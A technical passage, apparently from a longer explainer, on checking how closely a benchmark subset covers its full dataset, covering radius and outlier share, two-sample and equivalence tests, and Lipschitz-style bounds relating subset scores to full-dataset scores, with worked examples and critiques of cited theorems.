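The largest distance among random draws from the dataset is only a lower bound on the covering radius, because the draws can miss the farthest item. If one of 10,000 items is far from everything in the sample, 300 random draws miss it 97% of the time, and the measured distances are then the same whether that item's distance is 2 or 2,000. A 95% chance of finding it would take 9,500 draws. The outlier share doesn't have this problem because a single item hardly changes it.

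Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for the mean distance only if the distances have a known maximum. Two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the average distance over 300 draws is within 0.16 of the dataset's mean distance with 95% confidence. That margin is wide if the mean distance is around 0.4.

Computer scientists have studied the harder problem of using draws from a dataset to test whether any k balls of a given radius could cover it, when no sample has been chosen yet. Ding describes a method by Alon and colleagues that also allows for outliers. It distinguishes datasets that k balls can cover from those where every set of k balls, possibly larger ones, would miss more than a share ε of the items. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) proves that a number of draws that grows with k times the number of dimensions is enough for a similar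 test. For 200 balls, 1,000 dimensions and ε = 1%, the formula gives hundreds of millions of draws, before constant factors. Checking one fixed sample takes only about 300 draws, whatever the sample size or number of dimensions, because the sample was chosen without using those draws.

### What invalidates the check

An evaluator loses that advantage by using the same draws to choose the sample and to check it. Suppose the evaluator gets 500 random items from a restricted dataset, picks the 200 that best cover all 500, and then counts how many of the 500 are uncovered. The count will be too low, because the 200 chosen items are at distance 0 and were picked to be close to the other 300. The binomial limit doesn't apply to this count. The evaluator should set some of the draws aside for the check and choose the sample without looking at them.

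Adjusting r after seeing the result has a similar effect, and so does trying several embedding models and reporting the one that makes the sample look closest. Either practice can mislead even in the exact check, where every distance is correct.

Repeating the draws until the result is good also invalidates the limit. If 1% of the dataset's items are uncovered, a set of 300 draws has a 4.9% chance of containing none of them. An evaluator who allows ten attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such set. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for a similar audit, which puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of a detector of AI-written text. The auditor must fix the procedure and the number of draws first, draw independently, and not let the results decide when to stop. If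 these conditions hold and 2,995 draws produce no false alarm, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

Near-copies can keep the outlier share low even when the sample misses most of the distinct questions, so the evaluator should merge them and repeat the count. Duplicates also matter when the draws come in batches. If the evaluator draws 30 documents and takes ten similar questions from each, the 300 questions may provide little more evidence than 30 independent draws, for which the limit is about 10% when none are uncovered.

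The check uses only the inputs, so no version of it can detect that someone chose the sample items knowing the models' scores on them.

### Checking each group

The overall outlier share can be low even when one group is badly covered, so the evaluator should also check each group. A sample that leaves 40% of a group uncovered can still pass at α = 2% if the group makes up only 5% of the dataset. With the whole dataset available, the evaluator can count the uncovered items separately for each topic, language or source.

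A group that makes up 5% of the dataset appears about 15 times in 300 random draws, and even if all 15 are covered, the upper limit on the group's uncovered share is 18%. Drawing from each group separately works better. If 59 draws from a group are all covered, the limit is 5%, whether the group has 500 items or 5 million. If a group has only a few dozen items, the evaluator can check them all.

Checking many groups increases the chance of a false assurance. With 20 separate groups, the chance that at least one of the 95% limits is wrong can be as high as 64%. An evaluator can keep the overall chance at 5% by allowing each limit only a 0.25% chance of error. Each group then needs 117 draws with none uncovered, instead of 59.

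A sample can leave out a group even when every group has a low outlier share. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite research in which choosing a geometrically diverse set of images did not necessarily improve the balance between men and women. This happens when the distance doesn't separate the groups. If an embedding barely reflects where a Portuguese post comes from, Brazilian posts in the sample could be close to every post from Angola. The evaluator should therefore also report, for each group, the share of items whose nearest sample item belongs to the same group.

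### Sample items from outside the dataset

Evaluators sometimes write new questions for a sample, for example because models may have seen the published ones during training. They then need to check the other direction too, by measuring how far each sample item is from the nearest dataset items.

DataEval, a software library for examining datasets, includes a tool for this. *Out of distribution data*, a page in its documentation, describes how the tool averages the distances from a new item to its nearest neighbours in the dataset (ten in the example) and flags the item if the average is above a threshold. Averaging over ten neighbours prevents one odd dataset item from making an odd new question look normal. The example sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, so about 5% of ordinary items should also exceed it. Ten flagged questions out of 200 would therefore be no cause for concern,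 but 60 would mean that many of the new questions are unlike the dataset. The documentation warns that the results depend heavily on the quality of the embeddings.

A sample of 200 rewordings of a single dataset question would easily pass the reverse check, so the check from the dataset to the sample is still needed. Very small distances can also be a bad sign, because if models have already seen a published question, replacing it with an almost identical one doesn't solve that problem.

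### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test is the standard statistical tool for comparing two sets of data, such as a sample and its dataset. Its null hypothesis is that both sets are random draws from the same distribution. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that the distributions differ.

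One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between the two sets:

1. Compute the MMD between the sample and the other set.
2. Pool the two sets, shuffle the items, and split them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between these two sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled values.
5. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

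Shuffling is a fair comparison because, under the null hypothesis, it makes no difference which set an item came from.

Another option is the classifier test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe in five steps:

1. Label the items from one set 0 and an equal number from the other set 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
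3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compute how likely such an accuracy would be from random guessing.

If the sample and the dataset come from the same distribution, the number of correct predictions follows the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. The classifier can also show where the two sets differ. The items it confidently and correctly assigns to the dataset are probably of kinds that the sample lacks. Its accuracy also depends on randomness in training, so *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which applies the test to driving conditions, trains the classifier repeatedly and reports the mean and spread. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that the classifier test is almost a special case of the MMD test,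 with a kernel that comes from the classifier.

### Why "no difference found" doesn't show closeness

Suppose a sample omits a tenth of the dataset but has the rest in the right proportions. Even the best possible classifier could tell the two apart with only 55% accuracy. It would label items from the missing tenth "dataset" and everything else "sample", since that is the more likely label. It would then be right on all the sample items and a tenth of the dataset items, which averages 55%.

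If the sample has 100 items, the evaluator could match them with 100 dataset items and hold out half of the 200 for testing. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test with 100 held-out items and a true accuracy of 55% finds a significant difference only about 26% of the time, so it would usually miss the omission. A real classifier trained on 100 items would probably do worse than a perfect one. With 1,000 held-out items, the test would find the difference about 94% of the time, but a sample of 100 is too small for that.

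Lopez-Paz and Oquab write that a test "accepts" the null hypothesis when it fails to reject it, and acknowledge in a footnote that this abuses statistical language. Anyone who takes "accepts" literally will conclude that the sample matches the dataset, when the test may have had too little data to detect a difference.

The result also depends on the choice of test. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers from two categories, with 138 examples for testing, one version of the MMD test found the difference every time, while a faster version found it only 24% of the time. Similarly, a classifier accuracy of 50% means only that this classifier can't distinguish the sets. According to *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), the estimate can be biased because it depends on the trained classifier, and a better one might tell the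 sets apart.

Using a test this way also makes small samples look better than large ones. The same difference usually gives a higher p-value with less data, so an evaluator could turn a failure into a pass by testing fewer items. Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that, with enough data, the test will reject almost any sample, because real distributions are never exactly identical. Medical and social researchers make a similar mistake when they use significance tests to check that treatment and control groups are comparable, which is one of the problems discussed in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference* (Imai, King and Stuart, 2008).

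An evaluator who has the whole dataset has little need for a significance test, because they can compute the MMD between the sample and the dataset exactly instead of inferring it. If they deliberately selected the sample, they also already know that the null hypothesis, that the sample is a random draw, is false.

When the dataset is available only through random draws, an equivalence test is more suitable. Its null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least a chosen margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they are close. Liu and Gandy develop two kinds of equivalence test for the MMD. One uses a normal approximation and can declare distributions equivalent too often, especially when the margin is small. The other uses resampling, which controls this error better but is less likely to detect that distributions are close. Both assume that each set contains independent random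 draws, so they don't directly apply to a sample that an algorithm has selected.

Choosing the margin is difficult because an MMD value has no obvious meaning. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, constructed pairs of distributions with identical MMD values and found that some pairs were much easier to tell apart than others at the same sample size. They suggest using the distance between two known distributions as the tolerance. They also explain that the shuffling procedure can't test whether two distributions are merely close, because if the distributions are allowed to differ, it matters which set an item came from, and shuffling no longer produces the values expected under the null hypothesis.

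### Comparing with random samples of the same size

Shuffling is still useful for putting a closeness measurement in context. If the evaluator pools the sample with the rest of the dataset, each shuffle produces a random sample of the same size. The evaluator can then compute every closeness measure for 1,000 of these random samples and compare the results with those of the selected sample to see how much selection improved on chance.

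In the ten-point example, {1, 11, 20} has a radius of 2 with one outlier, which is the best possible for three items. But 12 of the 120 possible three-item samples have the same radius, so a random sample would do as well one time in ten.

Some measures are informative only with such a comparison. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard drew samples of 31,306 people from census records for California and measured their geometric diversity, which is the volume that the data points span. A sample chosen to cover sparse regions scored about 3.6 × 10^27, while a proportional sample, drawn at random within groups by age, sex and race, scored 0.014 × 10^27. But on weekly hours worked, the proportional sample was closer to the full data, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.07, compared with 3.7 for the covering sample. The samples must be equal in size for a fair comparison, since a larger sample generally has a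 smaller radius whatever the method.

An evaluator should therefore also check measures that the selection method didn't optimize. A sample chosen for a small radius will probably have a smaller radius than most random samples, but it may have a larger energy distance (the version of MMD that uses distances) than all of them. In that case its proportions are wrong, and the evaluator should use cell weights or choose another sample. If the sample is no better than typical random samples on any measure, a random sample would typically be just as close and would also have Hoeffding's guarantee.

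The size of the improvement matters as much as the rank. Distances bunch together in high dimensions, so nearly all random samples may have a radius between 0.61 and 0.63. A chosen sample with a radius of 0.60 would then rank first out of 1,001, even though it is hardly closer to the dataset than the others.

The comparison is computationally feasible for most benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, for example, has 12,032 questions and about 72 million pairwise distances. A computer can calculate and store these once, then reuse them for each random sample.

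### What to report

In their review, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found ten conference papers that claimed their data were representative without justifying the claim. They recommend stating the purpose of the data, the sampling method, how well the resulting data fit that purpose, and any known limitations.

A report on a closeness check should also give the distance, the values fixed in advance, the results by group and the comparison with random samples. Such a report can be short, as in the following example. Its details and numbers are invented, and the ranges in brackets are for 1,000 random samples of the same size.

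| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate a model's average score on 10,000 customer-support questions by running it on 200 |
| Selection | Greedy facility location, using only the questions' text |
| Distance | Euclidean distance between embeddings of length 1 from a named model |
| Fixed in advance | Target radius 0.60, outlier share 5% |
| Radius at 5% outliers | 0.57 (0.61 to 0.66) |
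| Covering radius | 1.04 (0.99 to 1.12) |
| Mean distance | 0.41 (0.43 to 0.45) |
| Energy distance, equal weights | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.008) |
| Uncovered at 0.60 | 380 questions, or 3.8%, listed in an attached file |
| Uncovered by topic | Billing: 90 of 6,000 (1.5%); technical: 140 of 3,500 (4%); legal: 150 of 500 (30%) |
| After merging near-duplicates | 374 of 8,900 distinct questions uncovered (4.2%) |
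| Result | The sample meets the target overall but not for legal questions. Its proportions are worse than those of any random sample, so the score will use cell weights. Any separate score for legal questions will require more of them in the sample. |

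## What closeness proves about the score on the full dataset

Closeness checks compare only inputs, so a sample can pass all of them before anyone runs the model. To conclude anything about the score on the full dataset, the evaluator must also assume that the model scores similarly on similar inputs.

### The basic bound

Write f(x) for the model's score on item x, which lies between 0 and 1, and s(x) for the sample item nearest to x. The full score is the average of f(x) over the dataset. The cell-weighted score is the average of f(s(x)) over the dataset, because each sample item's score enters that average once for every item in its cell. The difference between the two averages is at most the average difference:

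|full score − cell-weighted score| ≤ average of |f(x) − f(s(x))|, over all dataset items x

Now suppose that the score changes by at most λ per unit of distance. This λ is the Lipschitz constant. If the sample is a partial cover with radius r and outlier share α, then:

1. A covered item is within r of its nearest sample item, so the two scores differ by at most λr.
2. An outlier's score can differ from its nearest sample item's by at most 1, because all scores are between 0 and 1.
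3. Outliers make up at most a share α of the dataset.

Together these give

|full score − cell-weighted score| ≤ λr + α

The bound is deterministic and holds however the evaluator chose the sample. It also holds for every model with this λ, including future ones. Using the individual distances instead of replacing each with r gives a bound of λ × M(S), where M(S) is the mean distance. Capping each item's contribution, λ times its distance, at 1 gives a tighter bound than either.

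The bound is useful only if the premise is very strong. In the invented report on 10,000 customer-support questions, a sample of 200 had a radius of 0.57 with 5% outliers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.096 for 200 random items. The bound λr + α is that small only if λ is at most 0.08. Embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the model's scores on any two questions could then differ by at most 0.16, and a single question would estimate the full score to within that amount.

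### Counting disagreements

If every score is 0 or 1, the difference between two scores is also 0 or 1, and the average difference is simply a share:

|full score − cell-weighted score| ≤ share of dataset items scored differently from their nearest sample item

This disagreement bound needs no λ and holds for any model, sample and distance, but computing it requires running the model on the whole dataset.

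In the ten-point example, the model is correct on points 0, 1, 2, 20 and 21, so its score on the full dataset is 0.5. The table compares two samples.

| | {1, 11, 20} | {1, 12, 60} |
|---|---|---|
| Covering radius | 40 | 9 |
| Mean distance | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Items more than 2 from the sample | 60 | 20 and 21 |
| Items scored differently from their nearest sample item | 60 | 20 and 21 |
| Cell-weighted score | 0.6 | 0.3 |
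| Gap to the full score | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The second sample has the smaller covering radius and the smaller mean distance, but its score is twice as far from the full dataset's score. The item at 60 accounts for most of the first sample's mean distance, but it can shift the score by at most 0.1, no matter how far away it is. The number of items uncovered at a radius of 2 ranks the samples correctly.

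A radius of 2 works here because the closest pair of items with different scores, 13 and 20, are 7 apart. Any item less than 7 from its nearest sample item therefore has the same score as it, so only the outliers can cause an error. The λr + α bound is much looser. The Lipschitz constant over these ten items is 1/7, so the bound for {1, 11, 20} is 2/7 + 0.1, or about 0.39.

The same thing happens with any right-or-wrong scores. Let Δ be the smallest distance between an item the model gets right and one it gets wrong, so λ = 1/Δ. If r is below Δ, every covered item has the same score as its nearest sample item and the gap is at most α, so the λr term is unnecessary. If r is Δ or more, λr is at least 1 and the bound is useless. Real datasets contain pairs like "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 97 a prime number?", and many models will not get both right, so Δ is probably tiny.

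*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that allows some such pairs. It considers a classifier that gives each item the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The classifier's error rate is at most the share of items farther than r from every labelled item, plus the share that have a differently labelled item within r. If the labels are "right" and "wrong", this sum also bounds the gap between the full score and the cell-weighted score. A larger r reduces the first share and increases the second. For {1, 12, 60}, the sum is 0.2 when r is 2. When r is 8, only the item at 21 is farther than r from every sampled item, but six of the ten items have a differently scored item within r, so the sum rises to 0.7.

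The real error is often far below the disagreement share, as in Kjorvezir and colleagues' tests, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. But closeness doesn't guarantee that they cancel, and mistakes that cancel over the full dataset may not cancel within parts of it. Yao and colleagues warn that a subset with too many items for some capabilities and too few for others can estimate the overall score almost perfectly while estimating the score for every capability badly. They therefore also report the error for each capability.

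### No premise, almost no information

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 100 fixed items from a dataset of 10,000, and the model gets 80 right. If nothing connects its scores on the other 9,900 items to these, it may get all of them wrong or all of them right. The full score can then be anything from 80/10,000 to 9,980/10,000, or from 0.8% to 99.8%. A smaller covering radius does not narrow this range at all. (A random draw would, for reasons unrelated to distance.)

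Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling*, give a worst case for methods that use only a small part of a dataset to estimate a model's total loss. Loss is 0 for a perfect response and larger for worse ones. In the worst case, one item picked at random has a loss of 1 and all others have a loss of 0. No such method can reliably estimate the total loss to within a small fraction of its value, because it will usually miss the one item with a nonzero loss. This is harmless for an average score, since the missed item changes the average of a dataset of N items by only 1/N, but it matters to someone looking for a rare failure.

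### Where λ could come from

Sener and Savarese derive a Lipschitz constant for convolutional neural networks, a type of image classifier. With C classes and m layers, it is (√(C − 1)/C) × w^m, where w is the largest total weight entering any neuron. For ten classes, 16 layers and w = 2, this is about 19,700, which makes λr too large to be useful at any realistic radius. They point out that w can be made arbitrarily small without changing which label the network prefers. However, shrinking the weights also makes the network's probabilities more equal, which raises its loss.

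No comparable formula exists for a language model and embeddings from a different model. The language model doesn't take those embeddings as input, and if two different questions have the same embedding and it gets only one right, no finite λ is large enough to bound the difference in score.

The alternative is to measure how fast scores change with distance. Axiotis and colleagues clustered two datasets, the MNIST handwritten digits and a set of gas-sensor readings. They compared each item with its cluster centre, using the loss for the digits and the measured value for the gas readings, and divided the difference by the squared distance between the item and the centre.

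| Share of items at or below the ratio | MNIST | Gas sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 60% | 0.007 | 0.072 |
| 80% | 0.014 | 0.126 |
| 99% | 0.059 | 0.870 |

Axiotis and colleagues cite the bounded ratios as support for their smoothness assumption, but this support is weak because any finite dataset of distinct items has a largest ratio. The table is more useful for showing how unequal the ratios are. Raising the share of items covered from 80% to 99% multiplies the constant by four for MNIST and by seven for the gas sensors, and the table does not cover the worst 1%.

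An evaluator can deal with the fastest-changing items in the same way as with remote ones. If a share β of the items break the limit λ, each of them adds at most 1/N to the gap, so

|full score − cell-weighted score| ≤ λr + α + β

The pair of questions about 91 and 97 then adds a little to β instead of making λ very large. Estimating λ and β still requires comparing distance with score agreement on earlier models, and the new model may behave differently.

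### Similar questions with different answers

A score depends on the correct answer as well as on the input. If two questions are nearly identical but have opposite correct answers, a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one of them right. Its scores on the two questions then differ because its behaviour is smooth.

Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, separates the two effects. Call a dataset item matched if its correct answer is the same as its nearest sample item's. For losses between 0 and 1, Equilbey's cell bound is

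|average loss over the dataset − cell-weighted loss| ≤ λ × D + τ

Here D is the sum of the matched items' distances divided by N, and τ is the share of items that are not matched. The constant λ now only has to limit how fast the loss changes with distance between items with the same correct answer. The bound holds because a matched item's loss differs from that of its nearest sample item by at most λ times the distance between them, and an unmatched item's loss differs by at most 1. The proof requires neither the triangle inequality nor any assumption about how the dataset or the sample was produced.

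Equilbey studies how to choose training images when most labels are unknown and nobody can compute τ in advance. An evaluator usually has the answer key for the whole dataset and can compute τ by counting. τ is informative for tasks with few possible answers, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech. In an exam with ten lettered options per question, the letters have nothing to do with the content, so about 90% of questions would have a different letter from their nearest neighbour. The bound would then be useless even if the model did equally well on each question and its nearest neighbour.

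### The unweighted score

These bounds apply only to the cell-weighted score. No radius or mean distance can bound the error of an unweighted average, such as the one Yao and colleagues use. In the earlier example with 990 near-copies of A and 10 of B, every distance was almost zero, but the unweighted score was still off by 0.49.

The equal-weight Wasserstein distance W does give a bound. Mahmood, Fidler and Law (2021), in *Low-Budget Active Learning via Wasserstein Distance*, prove one for a model with fixed parameters. If the score depends only on the input, it reduces to

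|full score − unweighted score| ≤ λ × W

The plan behind W matches every bit of the dataset with a bit of the sample, and the scores in each matched pair differ by at most λ times the distance between them. For {1, 11, 20}, W is 5.13 and λ is 1/7, so the bound is 0.73, while the actual gap is 0.17. Leaving a share α unmatched on both sides adds at most α to the gap and removes the matches that are farthest apart. With the item at 60 unmatched (α = 0.1), the distance term falls from 5.13 to 1.03, and the bound falls to 1.03/7 + 0.1, or 0.25.

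When correct answers vary, the theorem of Mahmood and colleagues has a second term, ε × K × C. C is the number of classes, ε is how much a difference in label counts towards the distance, and K is the Lipschitz constant for this combined distance. The term doesn't vanish for small ε, although they write that it does. The K they derive in their appendix is at least 1/ε, so K grows as ε shrinks and the term never falls below C, which is at least as large as the maximum loss.

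### When grades are partly luck

A model's probability of answering correctly can vary smoothly even though each grade is 0 or 1. If the model picks its responses at random, as chatbots commonly do, an evaluator could apply the λr + α bound to these probabilities. One attempt per sample item gives a noisy measurement of them, and the amount of noise depends on the weights.

*Active Learning for WBAN-based Health Monitoring* (2024), which deals with data from body-worn sensors, has a term of this kind in its bound for weighted samples. The term grows with the sum of the squared weights. For grades between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin

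√( ln(2/δ) × Σ w(s)² / 2 ), summed over sample items s

where w(s) is the item's share of the total weight and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With 200 equal cells and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.096, exactly the same as for 200 random items. If one cell holds 10% of the dataset and the other 199 share the rest equally, it is 0.16. This noise comes on top of λr + α, and a better cover cannot remove it. More attempts per item can.

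### The radius theorem

The idea of bounding a loss by a covering radius comes from Sener and Savarese's work on choosing training images. Their theorem concerns a classifier trained on the chosen sample, and states that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

|average loss over the dataset − average loss over the sample| ≤ r × (λ₁ + λ₂ × L × C) + L × √( ln(1/γ) / (2N) )

L is the largest possible loss and C is the number of classes. λ₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the image, and λ₂ limits how fast the probability of each label changes. Labels are random in this setting, since two people might label the same blurred photograph differently. The proof follows a single image x:

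1. Some sample image s lies within r of x.
2. Replace the label probabilities at x with those at s. This changes the expected loss by at most r × λ₂ × L × C.
3. Replace the loss at x with the loss at s. This changes it by at most r × λ₁.
4. The loss at s is zero by assumption, so nothing else remains.
5. Average over all N images, and use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for the luck of the actual labels.

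Step 4 assumes zero loss on the training sample, which Sener and Savarese admit is not entirely realistic. Neural networks often come close to zero loss on data they have trained on. In an evaluation, though, zero loss means the model gets every sample item right, so the assumption rules out nearly every interesting case. For example, the theorem does not apply to a model that scores 80% on the sample.

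The assumption that every loss in the sample is zero also explains why the theorem can use an unweighted average, since all weights then give the same result. If the sample score is 80%, some losses are not zero, so the theorem doesn't apply and the choice of weights can change the score.

Zero training loss isn't even sufficient for the bound to hold when labels are random, as Equilbey shows with a simple case. Every label is a coin toss, the sample is a single image, and the classifier predicts that image's label everywhere. The training loss is zero, and both Lipschitz constants are zero because neither the label probabilities nor the prediction depends on the image. The bound therefore shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but the classifier is wrong about half the time. Sener and Savarese's proof uses a stronger assumption, that the loss at each sample image is zero for every label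 the image could have received, and it is sound with that assumption.

Later papers have both removed a limitation of the argument and applied it beyond its original scope. *Active Learning for WBAN-based Health Monitoring* keeps the weighted training loss as a term in the bound, so the loss doesn't have to be zero. *SLAP* (2026) uses the theorem to justify choosing data for tuning language models, and assumes that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has a Lipschitz constant. Sener and Savarese say that their theory does not extend to cross-entropy, although their own experiments use it.

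### Does the outlier share belong in the bound?

Zheng and colleagues extended the radius theorem to partial covers. Under the same assumptions, with p as the covered share of the distribution and ε as any value above the outlier share 1 − p, they state that with probability at least 1 − ε,

average loss over the dataset ≤ r × (λ₁ + λ₂ × L × C) + L × √( ln( p / (p + ε − 1) ) / (2N) )

The outlier share affects the probability that the inequality holds and the small final term, which vanishes as N grows, but it does not appear as a loss.

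The theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose 90% of the distribution lies at the point 0 and 10% at the point 1, with the same correct label everywhere, and the sample is one item at 0. The model's loss equals the position, so it is 0 on the sample and 1 on the items at 1. All the assumptions hold, with r = 0, p = 0.9, L = 1, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. For N = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, the theorem implies that the average loss is at most 0.0105 with a probability of at least 80%. But about 1,000 of the 10,000 items have a loss of 1, so the average is almost certainly between 0.09 and 0.11. The inequality fails practically every time, and a larger dataset makes the failure more certain.

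The error is in the step from one item to the average. A single random item does have a 90% chance of being covered by the sample and having a small expected loss. But the proof applies this 90% to the average over all N items, as if the sample covered either all of them or none. In a large dataset, each sample leaves about a tenth of the items uncovered.

The outlier share therefore belongs in the bound. If α is the uncovered share of the actual dataset, Sener and Savarese's proof works for the covered items, the others have a loss of at most L each, and with probability at least 1 − γ,

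average loss over the dataset ≤ r × (λ₁ + λ₂ × L × C) + α × L + L × √( ln(1/γ) / (2N) )

For the test case with γ = 0.05, this gives about 0.11, which is correct. Yehuda and colleagues also include the uncovered share in the error itself. The difference matters when using such a theorem to interpret a score. With 5% outliers, the faulty version implies that the result is nearly exact except in somewhat more than one case in 20, while the correct version permits an error of five percentage points in every case. The results of Zheng and colleagues' experiments on training data are unaffected because they don't depend on the theorem.

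### Results for trained models and for fixed models

Several of these results are about models trained on the sample, whereas an evaluator tests an existing model that was not trained on it.

| Result | Model | Average over the sample | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| λr + α | Any fixed model | Cell-weighted | A Lipschitz constant for the score |
| Disagreement share | Any fixed model | Cell-weighted | Right-or-wrong scores on the whole dataset |
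| Cell bound of Equilbey | Any fixed model | Cell-weighted | A Lipschitz constant for each correct answer, and the answer key |
| Wasserstein bound of Mahmood and colleagues | Any fixed model | Unweighted | A Lipschitz constant for inputs and labels together |
| Radius theorem of Sener and Savarese | Trained on the sample | Unweighted, but every loss is zero | Smooth losses and smooth label probabilities |
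| Error bound of Yehuda and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour rule built from the sample | None | Few differently labelled items close together |

Bounds for fixed models also apply to trained ones, but the reverse isn't true.

Axiotis and colleagues have another result for a fixed model, which combines distance with chance. Their method runs the model on k cluster centres first. It then draws further items at random, favouring those that are far from their centre or whose centre has a high loss, and gives the favoured items less weight to compensate. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant λ, the weighted average differs from the full average by at most

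ε × (average loss + 2λ × mean distance to the centres)

with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The number of random draws is about 2/ε², or 207 for ε = 0.1. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 and λ times the mean distance is 0.5. The error is then at most 0.13, whereas the centres alone, weighted by cluster size, only guarantee 0.5. A wrong guess at λ makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that every item has some chance of selection.

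### How fine a cover has to be

Equilbey calls a bound informative if it is smaller than the largest possible loss, and asks how small a radius this requires. Suppose each image has one correct label, and let Δ now be the smallest distance between two images with different labels. The label probabilities jump from 0 to 1 over that distance, so λ₂ is at least 1/Δ. Sener and Savarese's bound can then be informative only if r is below Δ/C. The factor C comes from a loose step in the proof. Equilbey removes it with a bound that uses the mean distance and the cell-weighted training loss, and that requires only the sample images' labels to be certain. With the radius in place of the mean distance, this bound can be informative only if r is below Δ. When r is below Δ, every image has the same label as its nearest sample image, so copying that label would already label the whole dataset correctly.

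Equilbey measured these scales on 2,000 MNIST images with eight distances. Four ignore the labels: raw pixels, pixels scaled for cosine distance, 50 principal components (the directions in which the images vary most), and 128 random features. The other four come from networks trained on between 100 and 20,000 other labelled images. With raw pixels, the closest two images of different digits are 3.78 apart. A tenth of that is 0.38, but no two images are closer than 1.45, so a radius of 0.38 requires the whole dataset as the sample. The same was true of the other seven distances, and would be even if the factor C were halved.

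The next table gives the sample size, as a percentage of the 2,000 images, that each distance requires after the factor C is removed. The minimum in the second column follows from the factor-2 guarantee of farthest-first selection.

| Distance | Radius below Δ, any sample | Radius below Δ, farthest-first | Mean distance below Δ, greedy k-medoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | at least 18.7% | 89.5% | 27.8% |
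| Pixels, cosine | at least 8.6% | 88.8% | 20.8% |
| 50 principal components | at least 29.3% | 88.5% | 28.9% |
| 128 random features | at least 40.4% | 93.3% | 35.8% |
| Network trained on 100 labels | at least 28.5% | 87.8% | 28.1% |
| Network trained on 1,000 labels | at least 40.8% | 90.2% | 32.6% |
| Network trained on 5,000 labels | at least 29.7% | 87.7% | 27.8% |
| Network trained on 20,000 labels | at least 30.1% | 88.0% | 27.7% |

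With raw pixels, a sample needs at least 374 images to reach a radius that small, and farthest-first selection (greedy k-center) uses 1,790. Better features hardly help, since a sample still needs at least 602 images when distance is measured with the network trained on 20,000 labels, which recognises 95% of digits correctly. On a second set of 1,297 smaller digit images, the minimum is only 3.3% of the images, but farthest-first selection uses 53.9%.

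Equilbey then trained simple classifiers on samples of up to 148 images and computed the terms of the cell bound. These are averages for the largest farthest-first samples:

| Distance | Actual gap in loss | Distance term, λ × D | Share with a different label, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.32 | 3.67 | 0.30 |
| Pixels, cosine | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Network trained on 20,000 labels | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.17 |

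The loss can't exceed 1, so a distance term of 3.67 is enough to make the bound uninformative. The same is true of seven of the eight distances. The exception is cosine distance, with which the classifier had learned so little that it responded almost identically to every image, with an average loss of 0.79. The cell bound on the gap was informative in 693 of the 750 runs with cosine distance and in none of the runs with the other seven. It was also informative in every run on an artificial dataset with two overlapping classes. So with fixed distances on images, the bound on the gap was informative only for a model whose output hardly depended on its input. Equilbey also retrained a small network after each batch of new images and measured distances between its internal activations. With these distances, the cell bound gave an upper limit below 1 for the average loss over the dataset in 195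 of 750 runs on the smaller digit images, but in only 2 runs on MNIST.

A worthless bound could still show which of two samples is better. Equilbey tested this by comparing random, farthest-first and greedy k-medoids samples of equal size. On the artificial dataset and with raw MNIST pixels, the sample with the smaller radius more often had the larger gap. On the smaller digit images, the radius tended to rank the larger samples correctly. Farthest-first samples had a larger mean distance on MNIST than random ones because the method picked isolated images. Greedy k-medoids samples gave a lower τ and more accurate classifiers than random samples on both image datasets, whichever distance Equilbey used.

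These rankings don't carry over directly to evaluation. A classifier has an unusually low loss on the images it trained on, which inflates the gap. On two of the datasets, this training loss caused the differences in gap between farthest-first and random samples. The geometry is more relevant, but the distance that matters to an evaluator is between items that the new model gets right and items that it gets wrong, which could be larger or smaller than the distance between different digits. Equilbey's figures also apply to full covers, and a partial cover could need far fewer images but would add α to the bound. The Lipschitz constants in the second table hold for every possible input. Constants for actual pairs of nearest neighbours would be smaller, but Equilbey does not report them.

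### Choosing the sample with the scores known

The λr + α bound holds for any sample, including one chosen to make the model score well. If λr + α is small, choosing the sample this way can't raise the cell-weighted score much. But the closeness check measures only r and α, so a sample can pass it even when λ is huge.

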